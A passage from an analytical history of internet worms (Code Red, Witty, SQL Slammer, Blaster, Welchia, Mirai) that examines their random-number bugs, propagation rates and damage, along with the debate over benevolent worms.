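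Later worm authors reused old code too. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw, appeared on 4 August with a built-in end date of 1 October 2001. Paxson's lecture slides, *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (2005), record a new release that was due to stop in October 2003 and another in January 2004. Because of a bug, Code Red II's exploit worked only on Windows 2000 and crashed machines running Windows NT. The crashed machines could not spread the worm, but their owners could not use them either.

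### The attack on the White House

Code Red followed a monthly schedule. Copies spread from the 1st to the 19th, were supposed to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant until the next month. The second version appeared on the 19th, so it had only 14 hours to spread before midnight UTC, when hundreds of thousands of hosts were due to attack the site.

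The attack failed because the author had written the target into the worm as a numerical address. Web browsers look up a site's address from its name, so they can still find a site whose address has changed. Code Red did not do this, so when the White House changed its site's address, the worm still targeted the old one. It also checked that a web server was answering there before it started the flood, so many copies probably sent nothing. Five and a half hours after the attack was due to begin, Paxson (2001) wrote in the same Bugtraq discussion that he was seeing little traffic to either address.

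Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, an early account of the outbreak, that the internet had "dodged a bullet". They credited luck more than diligence and warned against expecting such weaknesses in future attacks. The seeding error was probably part of that luck. If Moore and colleagues are right that the first version already contained the White House attack, defenders had almost a week to read the code and find the target while the worm was still spreading slowly. If the author had seeded the generator correctly on the first attempt, defenders would have had to do this during a much faster outbreak.

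The calendar was deliberate, but once the target had moved, its effect was to stop the worm. This prevented few infections on 19 July, because the worm had already reached most of the servers it was going to reach, but it gave owners time to install Microsoft's patch before hosts with inaccurate clocks restarted the worm on 1 August. Most owners did not install it in that time. Every day from late July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 addresses chosen at random from those infected in the first outbreak. Only 32 percent of the servers were patched when the worm returned, and by midnight on 1 August it had infected about 275,000 hosts. The patched share then rose to 64 percent.

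Staniford and colleagues inferred from the slower growth in August, with a K of about 0.7, that owners had already repaired slightly more than half of the servers. The survey is better evidence because it tested the servers directly.

Code Red's attack on the White House failed, but its probes crashed or restarted printers, routers and other devices with built-in web pages, none of which it could infect. Its author probably did not plan this. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that recovering from Code Red and Code Red II cost $2.6 billion, although such totals are as hard to verify as those for the Morris worm.

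### Witty

Witty's author clearly meant to do damage. The worm appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004, California time, one day after eEye published a flaw in firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems. It fitted into a single data packet and infected about 12,000 hosts, most of them within 45 minutes, according to CAIDA (2004). In *Witty once more*, on the blog of the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) argued that the true number was probably higher, because many machines destroyed their own data before anyone could observe them.

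An infected host sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, which took about a minute at the average speed CAIDA measured. The worm then picked one of eight disk numbers at random. If the host had that disk, the worm overwrote a random block of about 64 kilobytes, and the cycle began again. A host with one disk therefore lost a block every seven or eight minutes on average. The slow pace may have been intentional, since a host that crashes immediately cannot spread the worm.

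Three months after the outbreak, Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, praised the execution as superb and found no significant bugs, especially in the random number generator. The next year Weaver and two other researchers found one there. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, started from the formula in the worm's code:

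X(next) = (214,013 · X + 2,531,011) mod 2³²

The formula multiplies the current number by 214,013, adds 2,531,011 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2³² (about 4.3 billion). Each result has 32 binary digits, or bits, and so is an internet address. The formula produces every 32-bit number exactly once before it repeats.

Witty built each address from the first 16 bits of one of these numbers and the first 16 bits of the next, and took a port number from the first 16 bits of a third. A single packet at a network telescope therefore revealed half of each of three consecutive numbers. The other half of the first number had only 65,536 possible values. Kumar and colleagues tried them all, calculating the next two numbers for each and comparing the results with the packet. For every packet, exactly one value fitted. This gave them the full state of the generator on that host, so they could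 run the formula forward or backward to work out what other packets the host had sent.

When they ran the formula through its whole cycle, they found that 431,554,560 addresses, or 10.05 percent of the total, never came up. Exactly as many came up twice. A miniature version of the generator makes the reason easier to see. Take an internet with 16 addresses, numbered 0 to 15, and a formula that multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, it gives

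0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then returns to 0. A worm that used these numbers as addresses would reach every host. Now suppose it joins the first two bits of each number to the first two bits of the next. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 3 is 0011, so the first pair gives 0000, which is address 0. The next pair, 0011 and 0010, gives 0000 again. Over the full cycle the worm tries addresses 0, 5, 10 and 15 twice and never tries 1, 6, 11 or 12.

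Kumar and colleagues traced the design to advice from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had shown that the leading bits of such numbers are more random than the trailing ones. The advice is useful to someone who needs a few highly random bits, but a worm needs to cover every address, and following it left some out. The code worked as its author intended, so the mistake was one of judgement. Weaver and Ellis thought the author had probably tested the worm on a couple of machines, but such a test would not have revealed that it missed a tenth of all addresses.

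The flaw spared fewer machines than 10 percent might suggest. Among the infected addresses, Kumar and colleagues counted 1,409 that the worm tried twice per cycle and 404 that it never tried. Some of the 404 were on a list of targets prepared in advance, and others probably belonged to machines that monitored traffic meant for other addresses. Overall, the addresses tried twice and those never tried were equally numerous and fairly evenly spread, so each group probably contained about 1,400 vulnerable hosts. If so, roughly 1,000 hosts escaped.

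The flaw did not slow the worm at the start, either. Witty generated some addresses twice, which made up for those it never generated, so a packet was as likely to reach a vulnerable host as it would have been without the flaw. Code Red's fixed seed had prevented exponential growth, while Witty's flaw only reduced N, the number of hosts within reach.

A separate bug may have exposed the machine from which the author launched the worm. One host sent packets only to addresses whose second half repeated the first, and none of them infected anything. Kumar and colleagues concluded that this host was running a poorly tested launch program, which had first worked through the prepared list of targets. They gave law enforcement the machine's address, which belonged to a European internet provider.

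### Why limiting errors are hard to count

Kumar and colleagues wrote that virtually all large worms have had significant bugs, including several in Slammer's random number generator. Paxson's slides describe botched spreading and payloads as the norm. But both judgements are based on worms that spread widely enough for researchers to study.

Code Red's first version might have received little attention beyond eEye's analysis if the second had not followed. Moore and colleagues' telescope was already recording traffic when the first version appeared, but they began monitoring closely only when the second caused a surge on 19 July. They then searched the earlier records for the first version.

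This can distort the record. Suppose that out of 100 faulty worms, 80 have errors that limit their harm and 20 have errors that enlarge it. If researchers document all 20 of the more harmful worms but only five of the others, errors will have enlarged the harm in 80 percent of the 25 documented worms, compared with 20 percent of all faulty worms.

Errors that limit a worm's spread can also go unnoticed in famous worms. Investigators have an obvious reason to look for a fault when machines are overloaded, but not when a host escapes infection. Researchers discovered Witty's missing addresses only because they reconstructed its generator for other purposes, a year after experts had examined the same code and found nothing seriously wrong. This bias matters less for estimates of total harm, because a worm that nobody noticed probably did little damage.

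## SQL Slammer: scanning with no speed limit

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, had mistakes in its random number generator too, but they barely slowed it. The worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It had no payload, but its traffic caused damage because nothing in the code limited how fast each copy could send packets.

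Slammer attacked SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program, and MSDE, a smaller version that came with many other products. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw, a buffer overflow, in July 2002. Six months later, many owners, including parts of Microsoft, had still not installed it. In *Slammer*, an early survey of the outbreak, Panko (2003) pointed out that the patch required a lot of manual work and that people often did not know they had MSDE. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had patched all of its servers in July, but infected desktop computers still clogged its network.

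### One packet and no reply

SQL Server listened for inquiries from programs trying to connect to it. These arrived by UDP, which lets a sender transmit a packet without setting up a connection first. A normal inquiry was one byte long, but Slammer sent one that contained the entire 376-byte worm and overflowed the server's buffer. With the addressing information that every packet needs, the packet came to 404 bytes. A vulnerable server started running the worm immediately after receiving this one packet.

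Each copy then repeatedly calculated a random address and sent the packet there. It did not pause or wait for an answer, and it had no counter or rule for stopping.

Code Red could not work this way, because it attacked web servers, which use TCP. Under TCP, the sender must request a connection and receive an answer before it can send data. Most addresses a scanning worm tries never answer, so the worm waits for each one until the attempt times out. Code Red's hundred threads together sent only about 11 probes a second, so each thread spent about nine seconds on each address, nearly all of it waiting.

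Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, called Code Red latency-limited and Slammer bandwidth-limited. Code Red had to wait for replies, while Slammer could send packets as fast as the network connection could carry them. More threads can make up for the waiting, but each takes memory and processor time. Code Red would have needed more than 200,000 threads to match the fastest Slammer host the team observed, which sent 26,000 scans a second.

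That host was close to the physical limit. A 404-byte packet has 3,232 bits, so a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry at most 100,000,000 / 3,232, or about 30,900, packets a second. Most hosts had slower connections, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000 scans a second. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, gives a rate of 280 scans a second even for a host with a 1-megabit connection.

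### How fast it spread

The team's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, estimated that each infected host at first infected about seven others a minute, and gave a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. These figures do not quite agree. In the logistic equation, an initial infection rate (K) of 7 per minute gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 7 minutes, or about 6 seconds, because new hosts start infecting others at once. The published 8.5 seconds is close to 60 / 7, the average time in seconds that a host needed to infect one other. CAIDA's doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red fits the same calculation, 60 / 1.6, with a K of 1.6 per hour. The discrepancy is small compared with the difference in speed between the two worms.

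The scanning rate is enough to explain this speed. K is the scanning rate times the vulnerable share of all addresses, so with 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts among the 2³² possible addresses,

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² = 0.070 per second

and the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.070, or about 10 seconds.

The result depends heavily on the sending rate, which outsiders could only guess. Saltzer (2003), in *Slammer*, assumed 1,000 packets a second and 50,000 vulnerable hosts. At that rate, a host would take about two minutes to find another, and the worm would reach nearly all of them in half an hour. He noted that the team had measured the worm spreading about fifteen times as fast as he had calculated, and suspected that there were many more vulnerable hosts. He thought a far higher sending rate unlikely, but the measured average of 4,000 packets a second explains a large part of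 the gap.

After about three minutes, all the copies together were sending more than 55 million scans a second. Data from Saltzer's home computer independently support this figure. At the peak, it received a worm packet every 80 seconds. If all 2³² addresses received packets at that rate, the total was about 54 million a second.

By then the worm was slowing its own growth. At the early rate of 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 hosts would have sent 300 million a second. The measured 55 million is about 730 per host, less than a fifth of that rate. Infected machines in the same organization usually shared one internet connection, so once the first had filled it, a second added almost no traffic. Some networks shut down under the load. Without congestion, the equation predicts that a worm starting from one host would have reached 90 percent of the vulnerable population in a little over three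 minutes. Congestion may have added several minutes, but people would have needed hours to respond.

### What a rate limit would have changed

*Slammer Worm Dissection* remarks that any single-packet UDP worm would probably spread like this unless its author deliberately limited it. The effect of a limit is easy to calculate. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016), a paper on defenses against worms, uses the same formula for K and points out that spreading time is inversely proportional to the scanning rate. Suppose Slammer's author had added a pause to the loop, so that each copy sent at most 10 scans a second. Then

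K = 10 × 75,000 / 2³² = 0.000175 per second

and the doubling time is about 3,970 seconds, or 66 minutes. With every vulnerable host infected, the whole worm would have sent 750,000 scans a second, about one seventieth of the measured peak.

| Scans per second from each host | Doubling time | Time from one host to 90 percent | Traffic from each host | Scans per second from all hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
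| 4,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 13 Mbit/s | 300 million |
| 100 | 6.6 minutes | 2 hours | 0.3 Mbit/s | 7.5 million |
| 10 | 66 minutes | 21 hours | 0.03 Mbit/s | 750,000 |

The table assumes 75,000 vulnerable hosts, a network that can carry all the traffic, and no intervention. The scenario in the first row was impossible in practice because the network could not carry 300 million scans a second.

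At 10 scans a second, an infected server would have sent less data than a dial-up modem could carry, and few owners would have noticed. The worm could still have reached nearly all of its targets within a day, so an author who only wanted to infect them did not need to flood networks with traffic.

A speed limit would have carried some risk for the author, since a slow worm gives defenders time to respond. With a doubling time of 66 minutes, a worm that started on one host would have infected only about seven after three hours, and in the real outbreak a substantial response began after two to three hours. But people responded that quickly because the flood of traffic was obvious, and they would probably have overlooked seven hosts scanning slowly.

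A time limit on scanning would have reduced the harm without slowing the spread. *Slammer Worm Dissection* points out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped scanning once it had infected everything within reach. If Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, the networks could have started to recover then instead of hours later. But defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines, which would have made the worm more dangerous if its author had wanted to use those machines later.

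### Two mistakes in the random number generator

Slammer's author seems to have intended to use the formula that Witty's author used a year later, which adds the constant 2,531,011. Computers normally store a negative number by flipping every bit of the positive number and then adding 1. The author apparently flipped the bits of the constant but forgot to add 1, which gives −2,531,012 instead of −2,531,011. The author probably planned to subtract this negative number, which would have had the same effect as adding the positive one, but the code adds it.

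The other mistake left an old value in a register, a small storage slot in the processor. Programmers often set a register to zero by combining it with itself using the XOR operation. Slammer's author used OR instead, which leaves the contents unchanged. The old value, which depended on the version of a SQL Server component, then altered the constant further.

Together, the mistakes replaced an odd constant with a multiple of four. The 16-address internet from the discussion of Witty shows why that matters. Its formula multiplied by 5 and added 3, and produced every address. In binary, 3 is 0011, and flipping every bit gives 1100, which is 12. If the formula adds 12 instead of 3, the addresses fall into eight separate loops:

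- 0, 12, 8, 4
- 2, 6, 10, 14
- 3, 11
- 7, 15
- 1, 5, 9 and 13, each in a loop of its own

A copy that starts at 0 tries the same four addresses forever, and a copy that starts at 1 never tries any other.

The last two bits stay the same throughout every loop. In the real worm, those two bits were part of the first of the four numbers that make up an internet address, such as the 5 in 5.20.30.40. A copy that tried an address beginning with 5 could also try addresses beginning with 1, 9 or 13, but never ones beginning with 2, 3 or 4. Each copy could therefore reach at most a quarter of all addresses.

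The mistakes hardly affected the worm as a whole, because each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its host had started. Copies therefore entered different loops, and the chance of entering a loop was proportional to its length. In the small example, one copy in four enters the loop 0, 12, 8, 4 and sends a quarter of its packets to address 0, so address 0 receives one sixteenth of all packets. One copy in sixteen starts at 1 and sends everything to address 1, which also receives one sixteenth. Across many copies, every address is equally likely to receive a packet, as with a correct formula. Code Red's first version lacked this protection because it used the same seeds on every server.

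Weaver and colleagues concluded that the bugs did not limit the spread much. The bugs may have spared some machines behind firewalls. A copy that got past a firewall often could not try any neighboring address, because none was in its loop.

The mistakes caused more trouble for the people counting victims. With earlier worms, one large network telescope was enough to list the infected hosts. Many Slammer copies never probed the networks the team was watching, so the 74,856 infected addresses the team recorded in the first half hour are a minimum. *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks* (Krebs, 2003) reports an industry group's figure of at least 160,000.

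The growth rate suggests a number between the two. If each host sent an average of 4,000 scans a second, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies about 88,000 vulnerable hosts, and a K of 7 per minute implies about 125,000. Both estimates are rough because that average is approximate.

### What the flood did

Most of the disruption started inside the affected organizations. An infected server on a 100-megabit local network could produce ten times as much traffic as a 10-megabit internet line could carry, so one server could cut off everyone who shared that line. Network equipment also failed, because it ran out of memory or processing power handling a large volume of data and a very large number of packets, almost every one with a new destination. Several switches crashed in the computer science department at the University of California, Berkeley. Panko describes a company whose firewall ran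 out of memory with only two infected servers behind it.

Incoming traffic could also overwhelm a network, especially one with many addresses. MIT had about 16 million, and each was as likely a target as Saltzer's home computer. He reports that traffic into MIT's network peaked at around 500 megabits per second and filled its 155-megabit link to the public internet.

Slammer also ran on database servers, which often handle a business's essential transactions. Bank of America told Krebs that most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of Saturday. Continental Airlines delayed and canceled flights after the worm overwhelmed its online ticketing systems and check-in kiosks. Its website was down for most of Sunday, and callers to its reservations line waited more than 140 minutes. South Korea lost almost all of its internet service.

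The worm disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, near Seattle. The center served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments. CBS News reported in *Internet Worm's Potential Is Scary* that dispatchers used pencil and paper for hours. A CBS analyst knew of no deaths from the outbreak.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), later told other plant operators that the worm had also entered the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant. The owner's firewall blocked the kind of packet Slammer used, but the worm bypassed it through a separate line that connected a consultant's company to the corporate network. It then overloaded the plant's network. Operators lost a display of safety information for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that controlled and protected the plant kept working, so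 the NRC did not consider the event significant.

The internet as a whole held up better than these cases suggest. *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Impact on Internet Performance* (Aldridge, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2003) compared delays and packet losses on about 2,350 paths between test machines with those of the previous six hours. About 40 percent of the paths got worse. A fifth of the test machines accounted for 86 percent of the affected paths, which indicates most of the trouble was at or near individual sites rather than on the main links.

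Aldridge and colleagues ran tests from 60 places on all thirteen root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns names into addresses. They found serious connection problems at only two and no degradation in the naming service. Panko repeats a press report from the day of the outbreak that the worm took down five, but the measurements are better evidence.

Local failures did have one effect far beyond the affected sites. Networks send each other updates about which addresses they can reach, and the number of these updates rose by a factor of 30 to 60 when the worm appeared. *Analysis of BGP Update Surge during Slammer Worm Attack* (Lad, Zhao and colleagues) explains that the routing system passes local changes on to the whole internet. A few small networks that keep losing and regaining their connections can therefore create work for routers everywhere.

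### Why filtering came too late

Slammer was unusually easy to block because all its packets went to port 1434. Few people needed that port for anything important, so administrators could discard everything sent to it from outside. Many sites did so within an hour. The worst effects ended between 09:00 and 10:00 UTC, about four hours after the outbreak began, and Aldridge and colleagues found little trace of them after 14:00.

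Filtering relieved the congestion but did almost nothing to reduce the number of infected hosts. At the peak, a typical address received a worm packet about every 80 seconds. A vulnerable server open to the internet would therefore have received about 45 in an hour, and one was enough to infect it. According to Weaver and colleagues, there had been 30 seconds to a minute to respond.

A network engineer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory responded almost as quickly as a person could. Berkeley Lab's *Lab quickly clamps down on slammer worm* says he tried to check his mail from home at about 9:50 p.m. local time, twenty minutes after the worm appeared. When he could not connect, he dialed in another way and saw the flood at the edge of the lab's network. Only a dozen of the lab's systems became infected, and colleagues credited him with the first line of defense. But a vulnerable machine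 open to the internet would probably have received several of the worm's packets before he logged in, so the low number may mean that few machines were exposed in the first place.

The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center issued its first advisory about the worm 13 hours after it began to spread. The center said it had waited until it could give accurate information, but a White House official said the center did not have the right staff on duty that weekend.

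Only defenses already in place could have made much difference. A patched server was safe, and so was one behind a firewall that blocked the port, as long as no other connection bypassed the firewall. *Slammer Worm Dissection* also recommends that critical networks prevent a few machines from taking all the capacity, which would have imposed from outside the rate limit that the worm's author left out.

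### What the author wanted

Nobody has claimed responsibility for Slammer. The code has no comments or signature, and investigators never found the first infected host. The worm existed only in memory, so restarting a machine erased the evidence.

Much of the code came from a demonstration by David Litchfield, the British researcher who discovered the flaw. He had shown it at a security conference in August 2002 to persuade people to install the patch. Litchfield wrote in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010) that nobody had caught the author. He noticed that about half of the program sets values in one way and the rest in another, and suggested that two people might have written it, though he called this only a theory. One person who combined borrowed code with new code could have left the same pattern. *So, Who Wrote the Slammer Worm?* (Naraine, 2008) reported that Litchfield hoped somebody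 would search the internet for further signs of the culprit.

The worm does nothing except enter other people's machines and spread, so its author clearly intended both. It has no code to erase or steal data, and the author probably chose to leave that out. Panko thought the small packet left no room for a destructive payload, but a year later Witty's author fitted one into a single packet, though with a different exploit.

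It is much harder to tell whether the author wanted the flood. Slammer has nothing like Morris's reinfection check, but the missing rate limit is weak evidence that the author wanted to cause disruption, since the simplest loop sends at full speed and a limit would have required extra code. The release time is also ambiguous. It was half past midnight on a Saturday in New York, when American offices were empty, but many of the people who could have responded were also away from their desks.

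The mistakes in the generator suggest that the author did little testing. A list of a few dozen addresses from one copy would have shown that their first numbers always differed by multiples of four. Somebody who missed that could easily have missed what thousands of copies sending at full speed would do to the network. An unintended flood is therefore plausible, but a careless programmer can also want to cause harm. There is good evidence that the Morris worm did more damage than its author wanted, but nobody knows whether Slammer did.

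## Blaster, Welchia and the Deutsche Telekom routers: worms that disabled their hosts

Slammer did most of its damage to networks. Blaster, which began to spread less than seven months later, on 11 August 2003, also crashed many of the computers it reached. The crashes did not help its author, because a crashed computer cannot infect others or take part in an attack, and the computer's owner notices at once. A week later somebody released Welchia, a worm meant to repair the flaw that Blaster exploited, but it also caused significant damage. In November 2016, a worm based on the botnet program Mirai cut off about 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, by disabling routers that it could not infect.

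### One exploit, two versions of Windows

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a buffer overflow in Remote Procedure Call (RPC), a Windows service that lets one program ask another, often on a different computer, to do something for it. A patch was available immediately. Code Red and Slammer had attacked server software that few desktop computers ran, but RPC was part of Windows itself. Errata Security (2013) called Blaster the first worm to threaten all Windows desktops in their standard configuration. The blogger and colleagues had written an exploit within hours, and the blogger expected a public one within a week and a worm the day after that. The worm took 26 days to arrive, which gave owners time to install the patch.

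Blaster's author copied the exploit from a published program and added code for spreading and for attacking a Microsoft website. The exploit overwrote the memory address where the program would look for its next instruction, replacing it with an address that led to the intruder's code. The correct address depended on how each version of Windows arranged its memory, so one that worked on Windows XP was wrong for Windows 2000, and vice versa. With the wrong address, RPC tried to run whatever it found there and crashed. Because so much of Windows depends on RPC, the system then displayed a warning and restarted, usually after 60 seconds.

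Each copy of Blaster picked a Windows version at random when it started, Windows XP with 80 percent probability or Windows 2000 with 20 percent. It used that choice for every machine it attacked, without checking which version the machine was running.

Suppose that every wrong choice crashes the machine, that the machine comes back unpatched, and that each attack comes from a different copy. An XP machine then crashes an average of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 times before the worm gets in. For a Windows 2000 machine the average is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Most owners of XP machines would have had no warning before infection, while a typical Windows 2000 machine would have crashed several times. (A successful infection could bring down RPC too, so these figures leave out some crashes.)

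Wrong choices also slowed the worm. If half of the vulnerable machines ran each version, half of all attacks would fail, however the worm's author weighted the choice. A worm that always used the right value would have had twice the initial infection rate (K) and half the doubling time. The random choice therefore limited the number of infections but crashed more of the machines that the worm failed to infect.

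Even machines that Blaster could not infect were at risk. Windows Server 2003 had a built-in check that detected the overflow and shut down the affected service, which kept the worm out but forced a restart. CERT/CC (2003), the coordination center founded after the Morris worm, warned that a related flaw might still allow a denial of service on patched Windows 2000 machines.

An account in ACM Queue describes an organization whose pay systems kept failing during the outbreak and attributes the failures to the volume of packets reaching RPC. Volume may have contributed, but a single packet with the wrong address was enough to crash the service.

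### What the restarts told owners

Blaster's author wanted the infected machines to keep running. According to *Blaster Worm* (2003), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, the worm was meant to infect as many computers as possible and use them to flood windowsupdate.com with connection requests on certain dates. A machine that kept restarting would have contributed little to this attack. Microsoft distributed patches through its Windows Update service, so a successful attack could have hindered people trying to protect themselves from the worm.

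An owner whose computer restarted could tell that something was wrong, but not what. The restarts also left little time to download a patch, and CERT/CC published separate recovery instructions for Windows XP. Many owners may have had no warning at all. *Blaster Worm on the Move* (Fisher, 2003) reports that on the second day security specialists were struggling with large numbers of infected home computers whose owners might not know about the worm. Restarting a host removed the Morris worm and Slammer, but Blaster ran again when the computer came back up.

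This worsened a weakness in Blaster's random number generator. Like Slammer, Blaster seeded it with the number of milliseconds since the host had started. That worked well enough for Slammer, because the servers it infected had been running for very different lengths of time. A copy of Blaster that started automatically with its host would get a seed from a much narrower range. If all such copies started between 30 and 60 seconds after the machine did, for example, there would be at most 30,000 possible seeds, and so at most 30,000 random starting points among 4.3 billion addresses. Blaster then scanned in order from its starting point, so many copies would have scanned the same addresses.

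The worm nevertheless spread quickly, with the number of infected hosts at first doubling about every nine minutes. This was faster than Code Red but about sixty times slower than Slammer. A network telescope covering 1/256 of all internet addresses recorded nearly 15,000 infected addresses in the busiest hour and about 106,000 in a day.

Estimates of how many computers Blaster infected vary widely. On 12 August, *Worm Blasts Windows Users Worldwide* (Berniker, 2003) reported warnings that the worm might already have reached hundreds of thousands of computers. Firewall logs from tens of thousands of sites recorded up to 208,000 addresses probing the port Blaster used. Microsoft later said its removal tool had helped clean eight million computers in January 2004 alone.

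A telescope could easily miss infected hosts. Four copies in ten started scanning at addresses near their own machine, and the others could scan for a long time before reaching the researchers' block. Neither the telescope nor the firewall logs recorded any attempts from nearly 95 percent of the networks connected to the internet. Microsoft's figure may be too high if it includes later variants or repeated use of the tool on the same machine. The worm probably infected at least several hundred thousand hosts, and possibly millions.

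The number of active hosts began to fall within eight hours and then halved about every twelve hours for roughly four days. Owners were patching and disconnecting machines, and organizations were blocking the port. The restarts probably helped, although nobody has measured how much of the decline they caused. Even so, nineteen American research universities reported spending an average of $299,579 each over five weeks on cleaning up after Blaster and its variants.

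A year later, the telescope still recorded up to 4,100 infected addresses a day, about 4 percent of the peak. Most were on different local networks from those in the first outbreak, so the worm was still infecting new machines. Their owners either did not know about the infection or did not care enough to remove it. The removal tool had made little visible difference.

Investigators never caught whoever wrote the original worm, but they arrested the writer of a variant released two days later, who was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

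### Welchia, a worm built to repair

Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August 2003. It entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. In *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, Seltzer (2008) called it the most famous attempt to improve security with a worm.

A worm that repairs computers has to find them first, and its scanning uses as much network capacity as the scanning of a harmful worm. Suppose an office has 200 unpatched computers on a line that carries 10 megabits a second. If a repair worm reaches all of them and each copy sends 100 probes a second of 60 bytes, or 480 bits, they send

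200 × 100 × 480 = 9.6 million bits per second

and almost fill the line. The office loses its connection even if every computer now has the patch. Removing Blaster from the same machines would save only as much traffic as Blaster had been sending. The patches themselves add to the load, since every machine needs a copy.

Welchia also arrived too late to stop the main outbreak. Blaster had peaked within eight hours, and its steepest decline ended after about four days, three days before Welchia appeared. The telescope then recorded a new rise in the number of hosts probing the port.

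Even a repair worm released on the same day would have had trouble catching up. With a doubling time of nine minutes, Blaster could multiply about a hundredfold in an hour and a millionfold in three. A repair worm that spread equally fast but started an hour later would have had only about a hundredth as many copies while both were growing exponentially. To overtake Blaster, it would have had to scan faster, which would have caused more congestion. If released before Blaster, it would have broken into computers that no worm had yet attacked.

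### The argument over "good" viruses

The main objections to such programs were already familiar. In the 1990s, Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, collected them by asking participants in an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea. Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, used a broad definition of a virus that included worms. He arrived at twelve objections, six of them technical:

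- **Control:** The author cannot predict where the program will go, and so cannot test it on every system it will reach. Some of those systems may not exist yet.
- **Recognition:** Security software cannot reliably tell a helpful virus from a harmful one, and a false alarm can cost as much time as a real infection.
- **Resources:** The copies use processor time, memory and disk space.
- **Bugs:** An author who discovers a mistake has no practical way to correct or recall every copy.
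- **Compatibility:** The program may interfere with other software, for example with programs that refuse to run after any alteration.
- **Effectiveness:** A program that does not copy itself could do the same job without these risks.

Four other objections were ethical or legal. A virus changes people's data without permission, and they may lose their right to technical support. Bontchev described a visually impaired lawyer who used software to enlarge the text on his screen. When a fairly harmless virus infected his computer, the software's maker refused to help him until he removed it. An attacker could also modify a helpful virus to carry harmful code, and people who write harmful viruses could use the helpful ones as an excuse. The last two objections were psychological. Users lose trust in machines they do not control, and most people will reject anything called a virus.

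Asking for permission may not solve the problem. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that urgently had to start a program to keep a patient alive. If a virus held up the program with a prompt asking permission to infect it, and nobody was there to answer, the patient could die.

The objection about bugs applies to any worm on a network its author does not control. Ordinary software has bugs too, but its developers usually know how to get a fix to users. Bontchev observed that almost all viruses released up to then had significant bugs, which either stopped them from working on some systems or caused unintended damage. Someone writing a repair worm to catch another worm that is already spreading has little time to avoid such bugs.

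The objection about effectiveness is harder to answer, because better programming would not remove it. One of Bontchev's examples was a virus that encrypted disks to protect their owners' privacy. It worked so slowly when it spread that it was practical only with automatic spreading turned off. Another, proposed by the computer scientist Fred Cohen, would have traveled around a network deleting temporary files, which each machine could already do for itself on a schedule.

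Benevolent worms continued to appeal to people because ordinary patching worked badly. Schneier on Security's *Benevolent Worms* (2008) explained that persuading people to install patches is tedious, while a worm seems to turn this social problem into an enjoyable technical one. Schneier objected that the worm takes away the owner's choice. In Computerworld's *DEFCON*, a speaker at that hacker conference took the opposite view. He argued that most users did not update their antivirus software often enough and that somebody needed to "immunize the Internet as a whole". He compared good viruses to vaccines made from weakened forms of a disease.

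The analogy has limits, since doctors test vaccines before using them widely and can normally choose whom to vaccinate, while a worm's author can do neither. But the speaker had a point about people who do not protect their machines. An infected computer attacks other people, so its owner's consent is not the only thing that matters. A year after Blaster appeared, the telescope recorded attacks from roughly 90,000 local networks. This is a good reason to act against infected machines whose owners do nothing, but it does not justify a remedy that copies itself, because an internet provider can block the worm's traffic or disconnect the machine.

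Bontchev gave the best technical reply to his own list, proposing that a company publish a self-copying program and a cryptographic key for checking that a copy is genuine. An administrator who wanted the program would send out a digitally signed invitation specifying the program, the machine and how to enter it. The program would prove its identity on arrival and install itself only if the invitation was valid. Signed messages could later update every copy or terminate it. Only one copy would run on each machine, and it would leave other software alone.

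As a working example, he described companies that distributed antivirus updates automatically. Whenever an employee's computer logged on to the network, the software checked whether it had the latest version and, if not, offered to install it. An employee who refused could not use the network. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) said that Bontchev had covered nearly all the objections, and that antivirus companies by then updated their products in much this way.

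Bontchev also cited the Xerox PARC worm as a more or less successful case, but criticized it for not verifying its copies. Shoch and Hupp continued their experiments after the crashes, although Bontchev wrote that the crashes had forced them to stop.

Bontchev's proposal answers most of the objections by having the program wait for an invitation before it enters a computer. Such a program never reaches the computers of people who ignore their updates, which is what made Welchia attractive to its supporters. A worm can reach them by breaking in, but its author has no permission and no reliable way to correct mistakes. Bontchev accepted that most people would not regard a program that waits for an invitation as a virus at all.

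### Routers that failed without being infected

Mirai was a worm that built botnets from devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers. The original version infected them by trying manufacturers' default usernames and passwords. In 2016, its operators used hundreds of thousands of infected devices for some of the largest denial-of-service attacks recorded until then, one of which reached 1.1 terabits per second.

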